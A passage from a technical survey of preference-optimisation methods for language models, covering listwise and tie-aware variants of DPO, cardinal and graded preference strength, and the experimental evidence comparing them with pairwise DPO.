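Suppose that responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A comes first with probability 0.665, and B then beats C with probability 0.731. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.486.

DPO's derivation also works for rankings, because the normalising constant Z(x) again cancels. Writing r̂ᵢ for the implicit reward of the response in position i, the listwise DPO loss is

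$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{\hat r_j}}\right].$$

With two responses, the sum has a single term, −log[e^(r̂₁)/(e^(r̂₁) + e^(r̂₂))]. This equals −log σ(r̂₁ − r̂₂), the ordinary DPO loss.

A developer could instead split the ranking of A, B and C into three pairs and treat them as independent judgements. Their joint probability is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471. This is slightly lower than the Plackett-Luce probability of 0.486 because independent judgements can contradict each other, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles have a combined probability of 13% under the independence assumption but are impossible under the Plackett-Luce model.

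### Splitting a ranking or keeping one pair

Pairwise training on a ranking of four responses can use all six pairs or only one. Using all six keeps the order, since the ranking can be rebuilt from the pairs. It changes only how much weight each response gets and whether the loss treats the comparisons as independent. Using one pair, as common binarised versions of UltraFeedback do, discards two of the responses and five of the six comparisons.

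The next table shows how hard each loss pushes the implicit rewards of four responses, ranked A to D, at the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero. The last column is for a loss that keeps only the first step of the Plackett-Luce model, in which one winner competes against all the losers together.

| Response | Plackett-Luce | All six pairs | Best and worst only | One winner, three losers |
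|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.75 | +1.50 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| B | +0.42 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| C | −0.08 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| D | −1.08 | −1.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

Changing the learning rate can rescale a whole column, so the relative sizes of the numbers matter more than their absolute sizes. The six pairs push A up as hard as they push D down. Plackett-Luce pushes hardest on D, because D loses at every step.

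Keeping only the best and worst responses also exaggerates the difference between them. When A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, people asked to compare A with C would choose A 88% of the time. But among Plackett-Luce rankings that put A and C at opposite ends, A is on top 95% of the time, which is the rate a direct comparison would give if the gap in rewards were 3 instead of 2.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared fitting a reward model directly to complete rankings with splitting the rankings into pairs first. They assumed that the Plackett-Luce model holds and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Both methods recover the true weights, with an error that shrinks roughly as √(d/n) for n rankings. With enough data, the direct fit is more precise.

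If all the responses are equally good and the sample is large, a ranking of four gives as much information as 3.8 separate pairs when fitted directly and 3.6 when split into its six pairs. A ranking of nine gives as much as 12.3 pairs when fitted directly and 10.8 when split. Splitting wastes about 6% of the information in a ranking of four and 12% in a ranking of nine, while keeping only one random pair from a ranking of four wastes about 74%. On these assumptions, InstructGPT's developers lost little information by splitting their rankings.

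A more precise reward model does not guarantee a better policy. Zhu and colleagues construct cases where some responses are so rare in the data that a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward does badly, no matter how much data there is. They fix this by lowering the reward estimates for poorly covered responses, which works with either way of fitting the rankings.

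### Loss functions for ranked lists

Search engines also have to put lists in order, and researchers have spent decades designing losses for that task. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, applied several of them to language models. The one they recommend, LiPO-λ, takes the DPO loss for every pair in a list and multiplies it by a weight:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

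Here ψ is a quality label between 0 and 1, and τ is the response's position in the list when sorted by the policy's implicit rewards. The first factor gives less weight to pairs with similar labels, which a ranking alone would not allow because it doesn't show how far apart the responses are in quality. The second gives more weight to pairs near the top, so for the same gap in labels, a pair in positions 1 and 2 counts about five times as much as a pair in positions 3 and 4. The weights change during training as the policy reorders the list.

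LiPO-λ can skip pairs with equal labels, but Plackett-Luce needs a strict order and has to rank equally good responses arbitrarily. GraphDPO, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Pairs*, avoids this by sorting the responses into groups. Each response has to beat every response in the worse groups, but the loss never compares it with members of its own group:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{e^{\hat r_i} + \sum_{j \text{ worse than } i} e^{\hat r_j}}.$$

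The full loss averages this over all the responses that have at least one worse response. In an example from the paper, two of eight programs pass all their tests, three pass 60% and three pass none. Each perfect program is compared with the six worse ones, and each 60% program is compared with the three that failed everything. Training therefore uses 21 of the 28 possible pairs, leaving out the seven ties.

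If every group has one member, GraphDPO's loss is the Plackett-Luce loss divided by K − 1. If there are only two groups, such as right and wrong answers, each response in the better group is treated as a single winner against many losers. The formula also works for partial orders, in which some responses have no defined relation to others. The experiments used only ordered groups, and placed two programs in the same group if they passed the same number of tests, even if the tests were different.

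Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, take a different approach with a method called f-RPO. They use each ranking to define two distributions, one that favours highly ranked responses and one that favours low-ranked ones. Training estimates the divergence between them, a measure of how different they are, and each choice of divergence gives a different loss. With the total variation divergence and their recommended weights, the loss for a ranking of five is

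$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[0.40\,\sigma(\hat r_1) + 0.26\,\sigma(\hat r_2) + 0.07\,\sigma(\hat r_3) - 0.19\,\sigma(\hat r_4) - 0.54\,\sigma(\hat r_5)\big].$$

Each response has its own term, as in KTO, so this version in effect turns a ranking into a graded label for each response. Haldar and colleagues prove that if the policy can represent the optimum, a better response never has a lower implicit reward than a worse one. The theorem allows equal rewards, so it does not guarantee that all five ranks will receive different ones.

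### Tests against pairwise DPO

In a fair test of a listwise loss, DPO trains on all pairs from the same responses, with a similar amount of computation. The next table shows what the DPO baseline received in each experiment. Depending on the experiment, the "new method" is LiPO-λ, the better of two versions of f-RPO, or GraphDPO without reference solutions. Spearman correlation measures how well the policy's ordering of fixed responses matches the target ordering, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match.

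| Test | Pairs given to DPO | Measure | DPO | Plackett-Luce | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiPO, Reddit summaries | all pairs from 8 responses | win rate, % | 67.1 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| LiPO, dialogue | all pairs from 8 responses | win rate, % | 44.8 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| f-RPO, Qwen2.5-0.5B | all pairs from 5 responses | Spearman | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.165 |
| f-RPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B | all pairs from 5 responses | Spearman | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.154 |
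| f-RPO, Qwen2.5-7B | all pairs from 5 responses | Spearman | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.486 |
| GraphDPO, GSM8K | best and worst of 8 | accuracy, % | 87.1 | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| GraphDPO, MATH-500 | best and worst of 8 | accuracy, % | 82.7 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| GraphDPO, APPS | best and worst of 8 | accuracy, % | 68.4 | 68.8 | 72.9 |

The LiPO comparison is the fairest because every method trained on the same lists of responses with the same batch size. A 770-million-parameter model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model trained on human comparisons labelled them. Plackett-Luce did no better than DPO trained on all pairs, which fits the small difference in precision that theory predicts. LiPO-λ beat DPO by about 1 point on summaries, roughly the margin of error, and by a more convincing 3 points on dialogue. Since LiPO-λ is a weighted version of DPO on all pairs, its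 gain comes from the weights.

Human raters also preferred LiPO-λ. Shown one summary from each method, they picked LiPO-λ's 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and Plackett-Luce's 16%, and reached no majority on the rest. On dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. The only experiment that trained directly on human rankings was much smaller, with about 2,600 training prompts from the OpenAssistant dataset and three responses per prompt. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the dataset's best responses, DPO 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. There were only 155 test prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

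In the f-RPO tests, all methods took the same number of training steps, and each step used 16 rankings for the listwise methods and 160 pairs for DPO, or ten per ranking. DPO therefore trained on the same information and probably used more computation, because each response appears in four pairs. Plackett-Luce beat DPO by only 0.005 to 0.014, and the difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter model was within the margin of error. f-RPO beat DPO by more. However, Haldar and colleagues used the same learning rate and beta for every method, and DPO is sensitive to both.

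They also compared the quality of newly written answers, but left out pairwise DPO. The total variation version of f-RPO beat the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in 81% of comparisons, while Plackett-Luce beat it in 57%. Both methods were trained on the same rankings, so given this large difference, the choice of listwise loss seems to matter more than whether the loss is listwise.

GraphDPO's lead of about 5 points is harder to interpret because its DPO baseline trained on only two of the eight responses. Some of the gain may come simply from using the other six, and the experiments did not include DPO on every untied pair. On GSM8K and MATH-500, a program marked each answer right or wrong, which sorted the answers into only two groups. Plackett-Luce required an arbitrary order among equally correct answers, which may be why it did so much worse than GraphDPO.

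Another result suggests that the number of responses is only part of the explanation. With two responses per prompt, GraphDPO's preference loss is the DPO loss without the tied pairs. GraphDPO scored 88.8% on GSM8K in this setting, higher than the DPO baseline trained on a pair chosen from eight responses. The treatment of ties, GraphDPO's additional KL penalty or chance could account for this. Using four responses raised GraphDPO's score to 92.0%, and using eight added only another 0.4 points.

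APPS could test longer rankings because a program can pass some of its tests and fail others. Liu, Sun and colleagues report that GraphDPO improved on the starting model by 16.8 points on problems with two groups of responses, 25.9 points on those with three and 36.2 points on those with four or more. They take this as evidence that longer rankings help. But the two-group category contains 329 of the 400 problems, and they say elsewhere that only 47% of the problems produced two or more groups. The category therefore seems to include about 200 problems on which all eight programs did equally well, many of them perhaps too easy or too hard to improve on. The category with four or more groups has only 13 problems.

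*GroupDPO* (2026) also reports that training on groups consistently beats training on single pairs, and that adding a supervised term for the good responses makes group training more stable. The evidence for using more than one pair per prompt is therefore fairly strong. There is weaker evidence that a listwise loss beats DPO trained on all the pairs, and much of it comes from reward models and answer checkers rather than people.

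### Cost and unreliable ranks

Ranking several responses at once can take a person less work than comparing them two at a time, although ranking many long answers is still hard. A person who ranks four responses reads each once, while six separate comparisons involve reading each three times. Liu, Qin and colleagues add that ranking spreads the effort of reading the prompt over several responses. The saving is less certain for automatic judges. The reward model in the same paper compared every pair, so the number of comparisons grew with the square of the list's length.

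It may be fairer to compare a ranking of four with two pairs from different prompts, which also contain four responses. By the earlier calculation, the ranking is worth 3.8 pairs, nearly twice as much as those two. This assumes that people rank four texts as carefully as they compare two. None of these experiments tested that assumption by giving both methods the same amount of annotators' time.

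The middle of a ranking is likely to be its least reliable part. For the f-RPO experiments, five models or settings of varying ability wrote the responses and a reward model scored them. The typical gap between the best and worst scores was 17.9 points, but 12% of the lists contained an exact tie, and another 29% had two adjacent responses less than 0.5 points apart. Haldar and colleagues discarded both kinds of list, so their results show how listwise training works when the order is clear and give little indication of how it works with uncertain ranks.

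Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, keep such lists and change the loss. They mix the Plackett-Luce loss for the recorded ranking with the loss for the worst possible ranking:

$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_{\mathrm{PL}}(\text{recorded}) + \rho\,L_{\mathrm{PL}}(\text{worst}).$$

The worst ranking always puts the policy's implicit rewards in ascending order, so the program can find it by sorting them. With implicit rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a correct recorded ranking, the ordinary loss is 0.72 and the worst-case loss is 3.72. Setting ρ to 0.05 gives a loss of 0.87. The penalty grows as the implicit rewards spread apart, which discourages overconfidence. For two responses that the policy already orders as recorded, the method is the same as label smoothing with an error rate of ρ.

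To test it, Wu and colleagues corrupted the training rankings from UltraFeedback by either swapping the two neighbours with the closest scores or moving a lower-ranked response to the top. The table shows Kendall's τ on uncorrupted test data. Kendall's τ is another measure of agreement between rankings and runs from −1 to 1. In the corrupted rows, every training ranking contained an error.

| Model | Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 |
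|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | close neighbours swapped | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | false winner | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-8B | clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-8B | close neighbours swapped | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Qwen3-8B | false winner | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Swapping close neighbours did limited damage, even though it affected every list, whereas ranking the wrong response first ruined most of the training signal. This partly answers the objection about middle ranks, because a mistake between two similar responses leaves the rest of the order intact. A wrong winner also harmed training on rankings less than training on DPO's chosen and rejected pairs, because the remaining responses were still in the correct order. The robust loss helped most in that case but slightly reduced accuracy on clean data.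 Real annotators may make several mistakes in one ranking, which these tests did not simulate.

Longer lists did not always improve results when the policy generated its own responses and a reward model ranked them. With GPT-4 as the judge, Qwen3-8B beat the dataset's preferred responses 25.0% of the time after training on lists of two and 23.8% after training on lists of four. With the robust loss at a ρ of 0.05, it won 27.7% of the time with lists of two and 28.9% with lists of four. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer lists require the reward model to make finer distinctions, which adds noise along with information.

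### When the Plackett-Luce assumption fails

In *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, Nagpal (2025) shows that the Plackett-Luce model has the same form as the Cox model, which medical researchers use to study survival times. The Cox model assumes that one patient's risk of dying at any moment is a constant multiple of another's. When the model is applied to preferences, people's approval of a response replaces survival time, so the better response must be at least as likely as the worse one to exceed any given level of approval. This condition fails when an answer that half of people love and half hate is compared with one that everybody finds acceptable. Nagpal concludes that the model will probably misestimate preferences in such cases. Ordinary DPO can have the same problem, because the Bradley-Terry model it uses is the Plackett-Luce model for two responses.

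Rankings of three or more responses also require an assumption that pairs do not. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the odds of choosing one response over another stay the same whatever else is in the list. Near-copies violate this assumption. Suppose that A and A′ are almost identical, and that half of people prefer both to B while the other half prefer B to both. B comes first half the time and last half the time, but if all three have equal scores, the model predicts that B will come first a third of the time and last a third of the time. Fitting the model lowers a response's score more for coming last than it raises it for coming first. B therefore gets a lower score than A, and the model predicts that B would beat A in 44% of direct comparisons. Splitting the same rankings into pairs gives the correct figure of 50%.

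## Strength of preference, ties and reasons that a pair leaves out

Preference pairs, like rankings, put responses in order but don't show how far apart they are. Even when one careful person makes every judgement, that person may know that one mistake matters far more than another, that two responses are equally good, or that a single sentence decided the choice, but the pairs record only which response was chosen.

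### Why order alone cannot settle trade-offs

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use three prompts to illustrate the problem. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, and model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two. Someone who values the correction at 100 and each stylistic gain at 0.2 would strongly prefer model A, by 100 to 0.4. But in a preference dataset, model B wins two of the three prompts.

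No algorithm can always select the best available model if its data show only which response is better. Suppose that training can produce just two models. The first gives the better response to prompt 1, and the second gives the better response to prompt 2. Two developers agree about which responses are better, but one cares more about prompt 1 and the other about prompt 2. Their comparisons are identical, however many they make, so the algorithm has to give them both the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

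The theorem depends on a limited choice of models. If training could produce a model that gives the better response to both prompts, knowing which response is better would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum assume that only models close to the pretrained one are available, which makes trade-offs likely. They tracked 100 validation pairs during a DPO run and found that the loss rose on 27% of them, but this is weak evidence of trade-offs. Every margin is zero at the start of DPO, so a higher loss only means that the model ranks the pair wrongly. InstructGPT's reward models ranked about 30% of pairs wrongly, and much of that error probably came from disagreement between people.

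### What choice frequencies measure

RLHF and DPO appear to avoid the problem because the Bradley-Terry model infers numerical scores from how often people choose each response. Whitfill and Slocum object that these frequencies can misrepresent how much a difference matters. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling error over the same response with one, and accurate health information over dangerous advice. If 99% do so in each case, the model assigns both improvements the same score gap of 4.6.

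A more general formula makes the ambiguity explicit. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise in people's choices vary by prompt:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right).$$

Here q(x) is the amount of noise. A gap of 2 with a noise level of 1 and a gap of 20 with a noise level of 10 both give a preference probability of 88%, so even unlimited repeated comparisons can determine only the ratio of the gap to the noise. The ordinary model sets the noise to 1 for every prompt.

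Most datasets have only one judgement per pair, so they don't record how often raters would prefer each response, and a single choice is compatible with almost any strength of preference. But a network can pool evidence from different pairs. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have an accurate response and one with a minor error, and raters choose the accurate response 900 times. A network that recognises the pattern can learn a 90% preference even though no pair appears twice. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a guarantee of this kind for DPO. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the policy can represent the optimum, the bound on DPO's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs.

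That bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Strong preferences are hard to measure because exceptions to them are rare. With a reward gap of 5, people choose the worse response about once in 150 comparisons, and with a gap of 7, about once in 1,100. Telling these gaps apart takes thousands of similar comparisons, and a few careless clicks could hide the difference. Pooling can recover moderate differences in strength, but it works worst for the large ones that matter most in the medical example. Pooling also can't help when a difference is obvious but unimportant.

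### Asking what an improvement is worth

Cardinal feedback records how much better one response is than another, not just which is better. To collect it, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for the most they would pay to get the preferred response instead of the other. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, gave more than 25,000 such judgements on responses from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dataset. They reported that naming an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time each comparison took.

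The training method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), uses the stated value w as a target for the margin:

$$L_{\mathrm{CDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - w\big)^2\Big].$$

This is IPO's loss with w in place of one half. In two examples from the dataset, w is 6.34 and 0.13, so at the start of training the first pair has about 49 times as much influence as the second, whereas DPO gives both the same weight. In the first example, the rejected answer to a question about data structures is "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message that probably replaced the real response. In the second, both answers explain the term "nuclear family".

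On held-out pairs, the squared difference between the model's margins and the stated values was 56% smaller after CDPO than after DPO. Whitfill and Slocum argue that the two errors would have been similar if the payments were only noise. But CDPO directly minimises this error, unlike DPO, and would learn the payments' typical size even if they were very noisy. The reduction is therefore weak evidence of how well CDPO distinguishes important pairs from trivial ones. The payments' distribution is also more peaked than a logistic curve, which Whitfill and Slocum argue contradicts the Bradley-Terry model. But Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise in individual choices, and makes no assumption about how score gaps vary across a dataset.

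The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. Counting wins was usually good enough, but using payments helped in cases where it wasn't. Whitfill and Slocum chose this set-up after trying several in a pilot and seeing promising results, which may exaggerate CDPO's advantage.

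CDPO's advantage was much larger in a simulation where a reward model replaced the human rater. CDPO received the exact gap in reward between two responses, while DPO received only which one scored higher. CDPO achieved a higher reward after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. This is close to the best case for cardinal feedback because the gaps contained no errors. The simulated rater also never chose the lower-scoring response, so DPO could not learn the strength of a preference from how often each response was chosen.

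Training Mistral-7B on the real payments produced smaller differences. The first five rows of the next table show how often each model's implicit rewards put a held-out pair in the right order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated importance and classified improvements as substantive or stylistic.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
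| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Substantive improvements only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Stylistic improvements only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As intended, CDPO did better than DPO on important pairs and worse on stylistic ones. But guessing would score 50%, so neither model had learned much about these preferences. The results also changed greatly with beta. At 0.01, DPO ordered 50% of pairs correctly and CDPO 65%, while at 0.25 both ordered only 34% correctly. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won about 55% more comparisons than DPO, but both lost nearly all of theirs. Their scores on MMLU, TruthfulQA and AGIEval were almost the same. The theorem is sound, and the three-prompt test suggests that people can give useful answers about the strength of their preferences, but this experiment is weak evidence that those answers improve a full training run.

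### Whether stated strength is reliable

The payments in this study were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of economic experiments in which stated and real payments did not differ greatly, but those experiments concerned other goods. Their labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set of pairs. Some labellers also rated each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, instead of using money amounts.

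Combining amounts from different labellers requires a common scale, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes differences in wealth or generosity, but it also removes real differences in importance. If one labeller sees mostly medical questions and another mostly trivia, the adjustment makes the two sets equally important on average. The theorem concerns the developer's priorities, so the payments also have to come from people who share them, and a healthy freelancer may not value a correct dose as highly as a hospital would.

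Researchers can also measure strength of preference with simpler questions that don't involve money. The HelpSteer datasets use a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". *ResponseRank* (2025) describes other methods in which people move a slider, say which of two comparisons is easier to judge, or sort responses into tiers and state the distances between the tiers. Its own method infers strength from indirect signals instead of asking people about it.

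Strength labels may indicate which choices are stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged 75 comparisons a second time. They favoured the same response in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is so small that the gap could be due to chance. If it is real, people repeat a "slightly better" choice not much more often than they would by chance, but DPO treats it like any other choice.

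### Putting strength into the loss

The simplest method subtracts an amount from the margin that depends on the strength label k:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \tau\, m(k)\big)\Big].$$

In DPO with an offset (ODPO), the function m turns labels into numbers and τ sets their overall importance. The offset works like SimPO's constant γ, except that it varies with the strength of the preference. If τ is 1 and two pairs have strengths of 1 and 3, their weights at the start of training are 0.73 and 0.95, compared with 0.5 for both in DPO.

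Training on graded preference labels requires deciding how much a label such as "slightly better" should count. Khorasani and colleagues number the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead treats the labels as ordered categories, and its reward models learn the boundaries between them from the data.

Khorasani and colleagues also estimate the noise level q for each prompt. In their preferred version, they subtract the offset from the margin and then divide by q, so noisy prompts have the same threshold but a gentler penalty for missing it. They can't estimate q from a single comparison, so they train a small network on pairs from the whole dataset to predict it from features of the prompt. They acknowledge that the network's output may reflect task difficulty or other errors as well as label noise.

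With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this method beat DPO in 68.0% of comparisons on 400 HelpSteer3 prompts and 65.3% on 800, according to a reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO. The winning version also divided each implicit reward by the response's length, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from strength labels.

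Viano and colleagues start from numerical ratings. Their first method, ratings DPO (RDPO), adds the rating to the reward in the RLHF objective. If Δ is the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's, the derivation gives an offset proportional to Δ:

$$L_{\mathrm{RDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta\right)\right].$$

A smaller β₁ gives the ratings more weight. The second method, ML-RDPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty, (Δ − margin)²/(2V), where V is the assumed variance of the errors in the rating gaps. The penalty has the same form as CDPO's loss. Because the penalty is a separate term, developers can leave it out for pairs without ratings.

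RDPO's guarantee covers unreliable ratings. With the right β₁, its shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{C \cdot \min\{E_{\mathrm{DPO}},\, E_{\mathrm{rating}}\}}.$$

C measures how well the data cover the responses that a policy might produce, E_DPO is the error from learning from choices alone, and E_rating is the mean squared error of the rating gaps. Accurate ratings therefore improve DPO's guarantee, and inaccurate ones don't weaken it. But the right β₁ depends on the ratio of the two errors, and developers don't know that ratio. Viano and colleagues tried five values on one model and used the best one for their other models.

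They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested each on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six tests and was second or third in the rest. ML-RDPO was best in two. If the ratings are accurate, adding them to the reward counts quality twice, which has the same effect as a weaker KL penalty and may explain some of RDPO's advantage over DPO. With the settings in these tests, RDPO behaves like DPO with a beta of 0.05, while the DPO baseline used 0.1.

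The tests with damaged ratings support the theory more clearly. Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs. Llama-3.1-8B quickly got worse with a β₁ of 1/40, which gives the ratings heavy weight, but hardly changed with a β₁ of 1/10. Adding random noise to the ratings gave a similar result. With Mistral-7B, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO when half the ratings were missing. Both rating-based methods use only the gap between two ratings, so, unlike labels on single responses, they can't distinguish two good responses from two bad ones.

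Developers can also use strength to choose which pairs to train on. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that two common rules conflict. One keeps pairs with a large gap according to a reward model, and the other keeps pairs with a small implicit margin. Their own measure subtracts the size of the implicit margin from the size of the reward model's gap, so it favours pairs with a large gap and a small margin. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy favoured the right one by 5.5. The measure gives this pair 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. A reward model can score the wrong answer much higher, which is a reason to prefer strength labels from people when they are available.

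### Forced choices and discarded ties

When two responses seem equally good, developers usually either make the rater choose or discard the pair. InstructGPT's developers discarded ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's developers also removed pairs of similar responses before DPO, and that Qwen2's developers kept only the best and worst of several responses.

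Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties decades ago. In 1967, Rao and Kupper assumed that people notice a difference only when it exceeds a threshold α. If d is the gap in scores, then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(d - \alpha) - \sigma(-d - \alpha).$$

With a threshold of 1.1, two equal responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. In 1970, Davidson proposed a model in which the ratio of wins to losses is always e^d, however common ties are.

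Both models can be used to calculate what happens when developers ignore ties. The next table shows the gap that ordinary Bradley-Terry training would produce with unlimited data, if equal responses tie half the time and people forced to break a tie choose at random.

| True gap | Rao-Kupper, forced choice | Rao-Kupper, ties discarded | Davidson, forced choice | Davidson, ties discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
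| 1 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 2.80 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.51 | 5.05 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Under Davidson's model, forced choices halve every gap, which developers can correct by changing beta, and discarding ties does no harm. Under the Rao-Kupper model, forced choices shrink weak preferences by a larger proportion than strong ones, and discarding ties exaggerates weak preferences most. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) derives the formula for the forced-choice case, shows that the loss of strength has an upper limit (0.51 here), and proposes a correction for datasets that record no ties. The distortion in the table is moderate, so ties alone are unlikely to ruin a model's estimates of preference strength.

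When each pair has only one label, forced choices also add noise, because the DPO loss treats a random choice between equally good responses as a clear win. Over many similar pairs, the opposite labels cancel out, and the loss is lowest when the margin is zero.

Chen and colleagues built both tie models into DPO. Their Rao-Kupper version subtracts a fixed offset α from the margin for clear wins and uses the tie probability for tied pairs, which pulls their margin towards zero. At a zero margin, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities is the same as in the reference model.

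In translation experiments, researchers generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They treated the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tie. Adding ties to ordinary DPO kept the policy closer to the reference model but made its translations worse. DPO variants that model ties explicitly matched the quality of DPO trained only on clear pairs, with a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. Experiments on summarising Reddit posts gave the same results.

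Discarding ties left the DPO model with strong and apparently arbitrary preferences between translations of nearly equal quality. At a beta of 0.1, the model trained only on clear pairs gave held-out ties an average margin of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. With the Rao-Kupper loss, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation 1.3. The Rao-Kupper model recognised 71.7% of ties, compared with 33.1% for DPO, but its accuracy on clear pairs was lower, at 74.5% compared with 87.1%.

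None of these ties came from human judges, and Liu and colleagues also used language models to label theirs, so the experiments don't show how well tie models fit human judgements. How ties are handled doesn't always matter much, either. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict simple game environments, found small, inconsistent differences between discarding ties and counting them as half a win for each side.

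A tie can also hide two opposite preferences. In *EditReward* (2025), a study of image editing, each image in a tied pair was often better than the other on a different quality. *EditReward* turned each such tie into two training examples with opposite labels. If a model gives each image a single overall score, the two labels cancel and training favours equal scores, so the model has to score the qualities separately to learn from the difference.

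### Which part of a response decided the choice

Suppose a chosen answer gives the correct dose of a drug, along with a polite opening and three paragraphs of background. The rejected answer is shorter and gives the wrong dose. A doctor would choose the first because of one number, but the pair doesn't record that reason. DPO's loss weights the log-probability of every token in the chosen answer equally, including those in the background paragraphs.

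Irrelevant features should average out with enough varied data, but only if they are equally common in chosen and rejected responses. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways these features fail to average out. A feature such as length may predict the winner directly, or it may tend to accompany a quality that people care about, as when careful answers are also long. More data from the same source doesn't remove either problem.

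Their remedy is to take a chosen response, change only an irrelevant feature, such as its length, and label each version as preferred half the time. Training on these ties teaches the model that the feature shouldn't affect its score. A tie's influence depends on the current margin m between the two versions' scores through the factor tanh(m/2), which is 0 when the model already scores them equally and 0.76 at a margin of 2. Choosing the ties with the largest margins therefore reduced the model's reliance on irrelevant features as much as a larger random selection did. The method requires developers to know which features are irrelevant and to change them without changing anything else.

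Another approach is to make the two responses differ in only one place. If they share the same first 500 tokens, those tokens have the same probability in both responses and cancel in the margin, so only the tokens after the split affect the update. For example, suppose a web agent's two possible actions start from the same page state. If one sets a task's priority to High and the other sets it to Low, the preference can only be about the priority setting.

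Two attempts that split at one decision may go on to differ in many others, which can make it harder to tell how much the first decision mattered. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) trains agents to decide when to use a skill. It forces a split at that decision, ranks the two continuations by outcome and efficiency, and computes the loss only on the first few turns after the split. It also uses pairs of whole attempts, since a sequence of reasonable steps can still fail.

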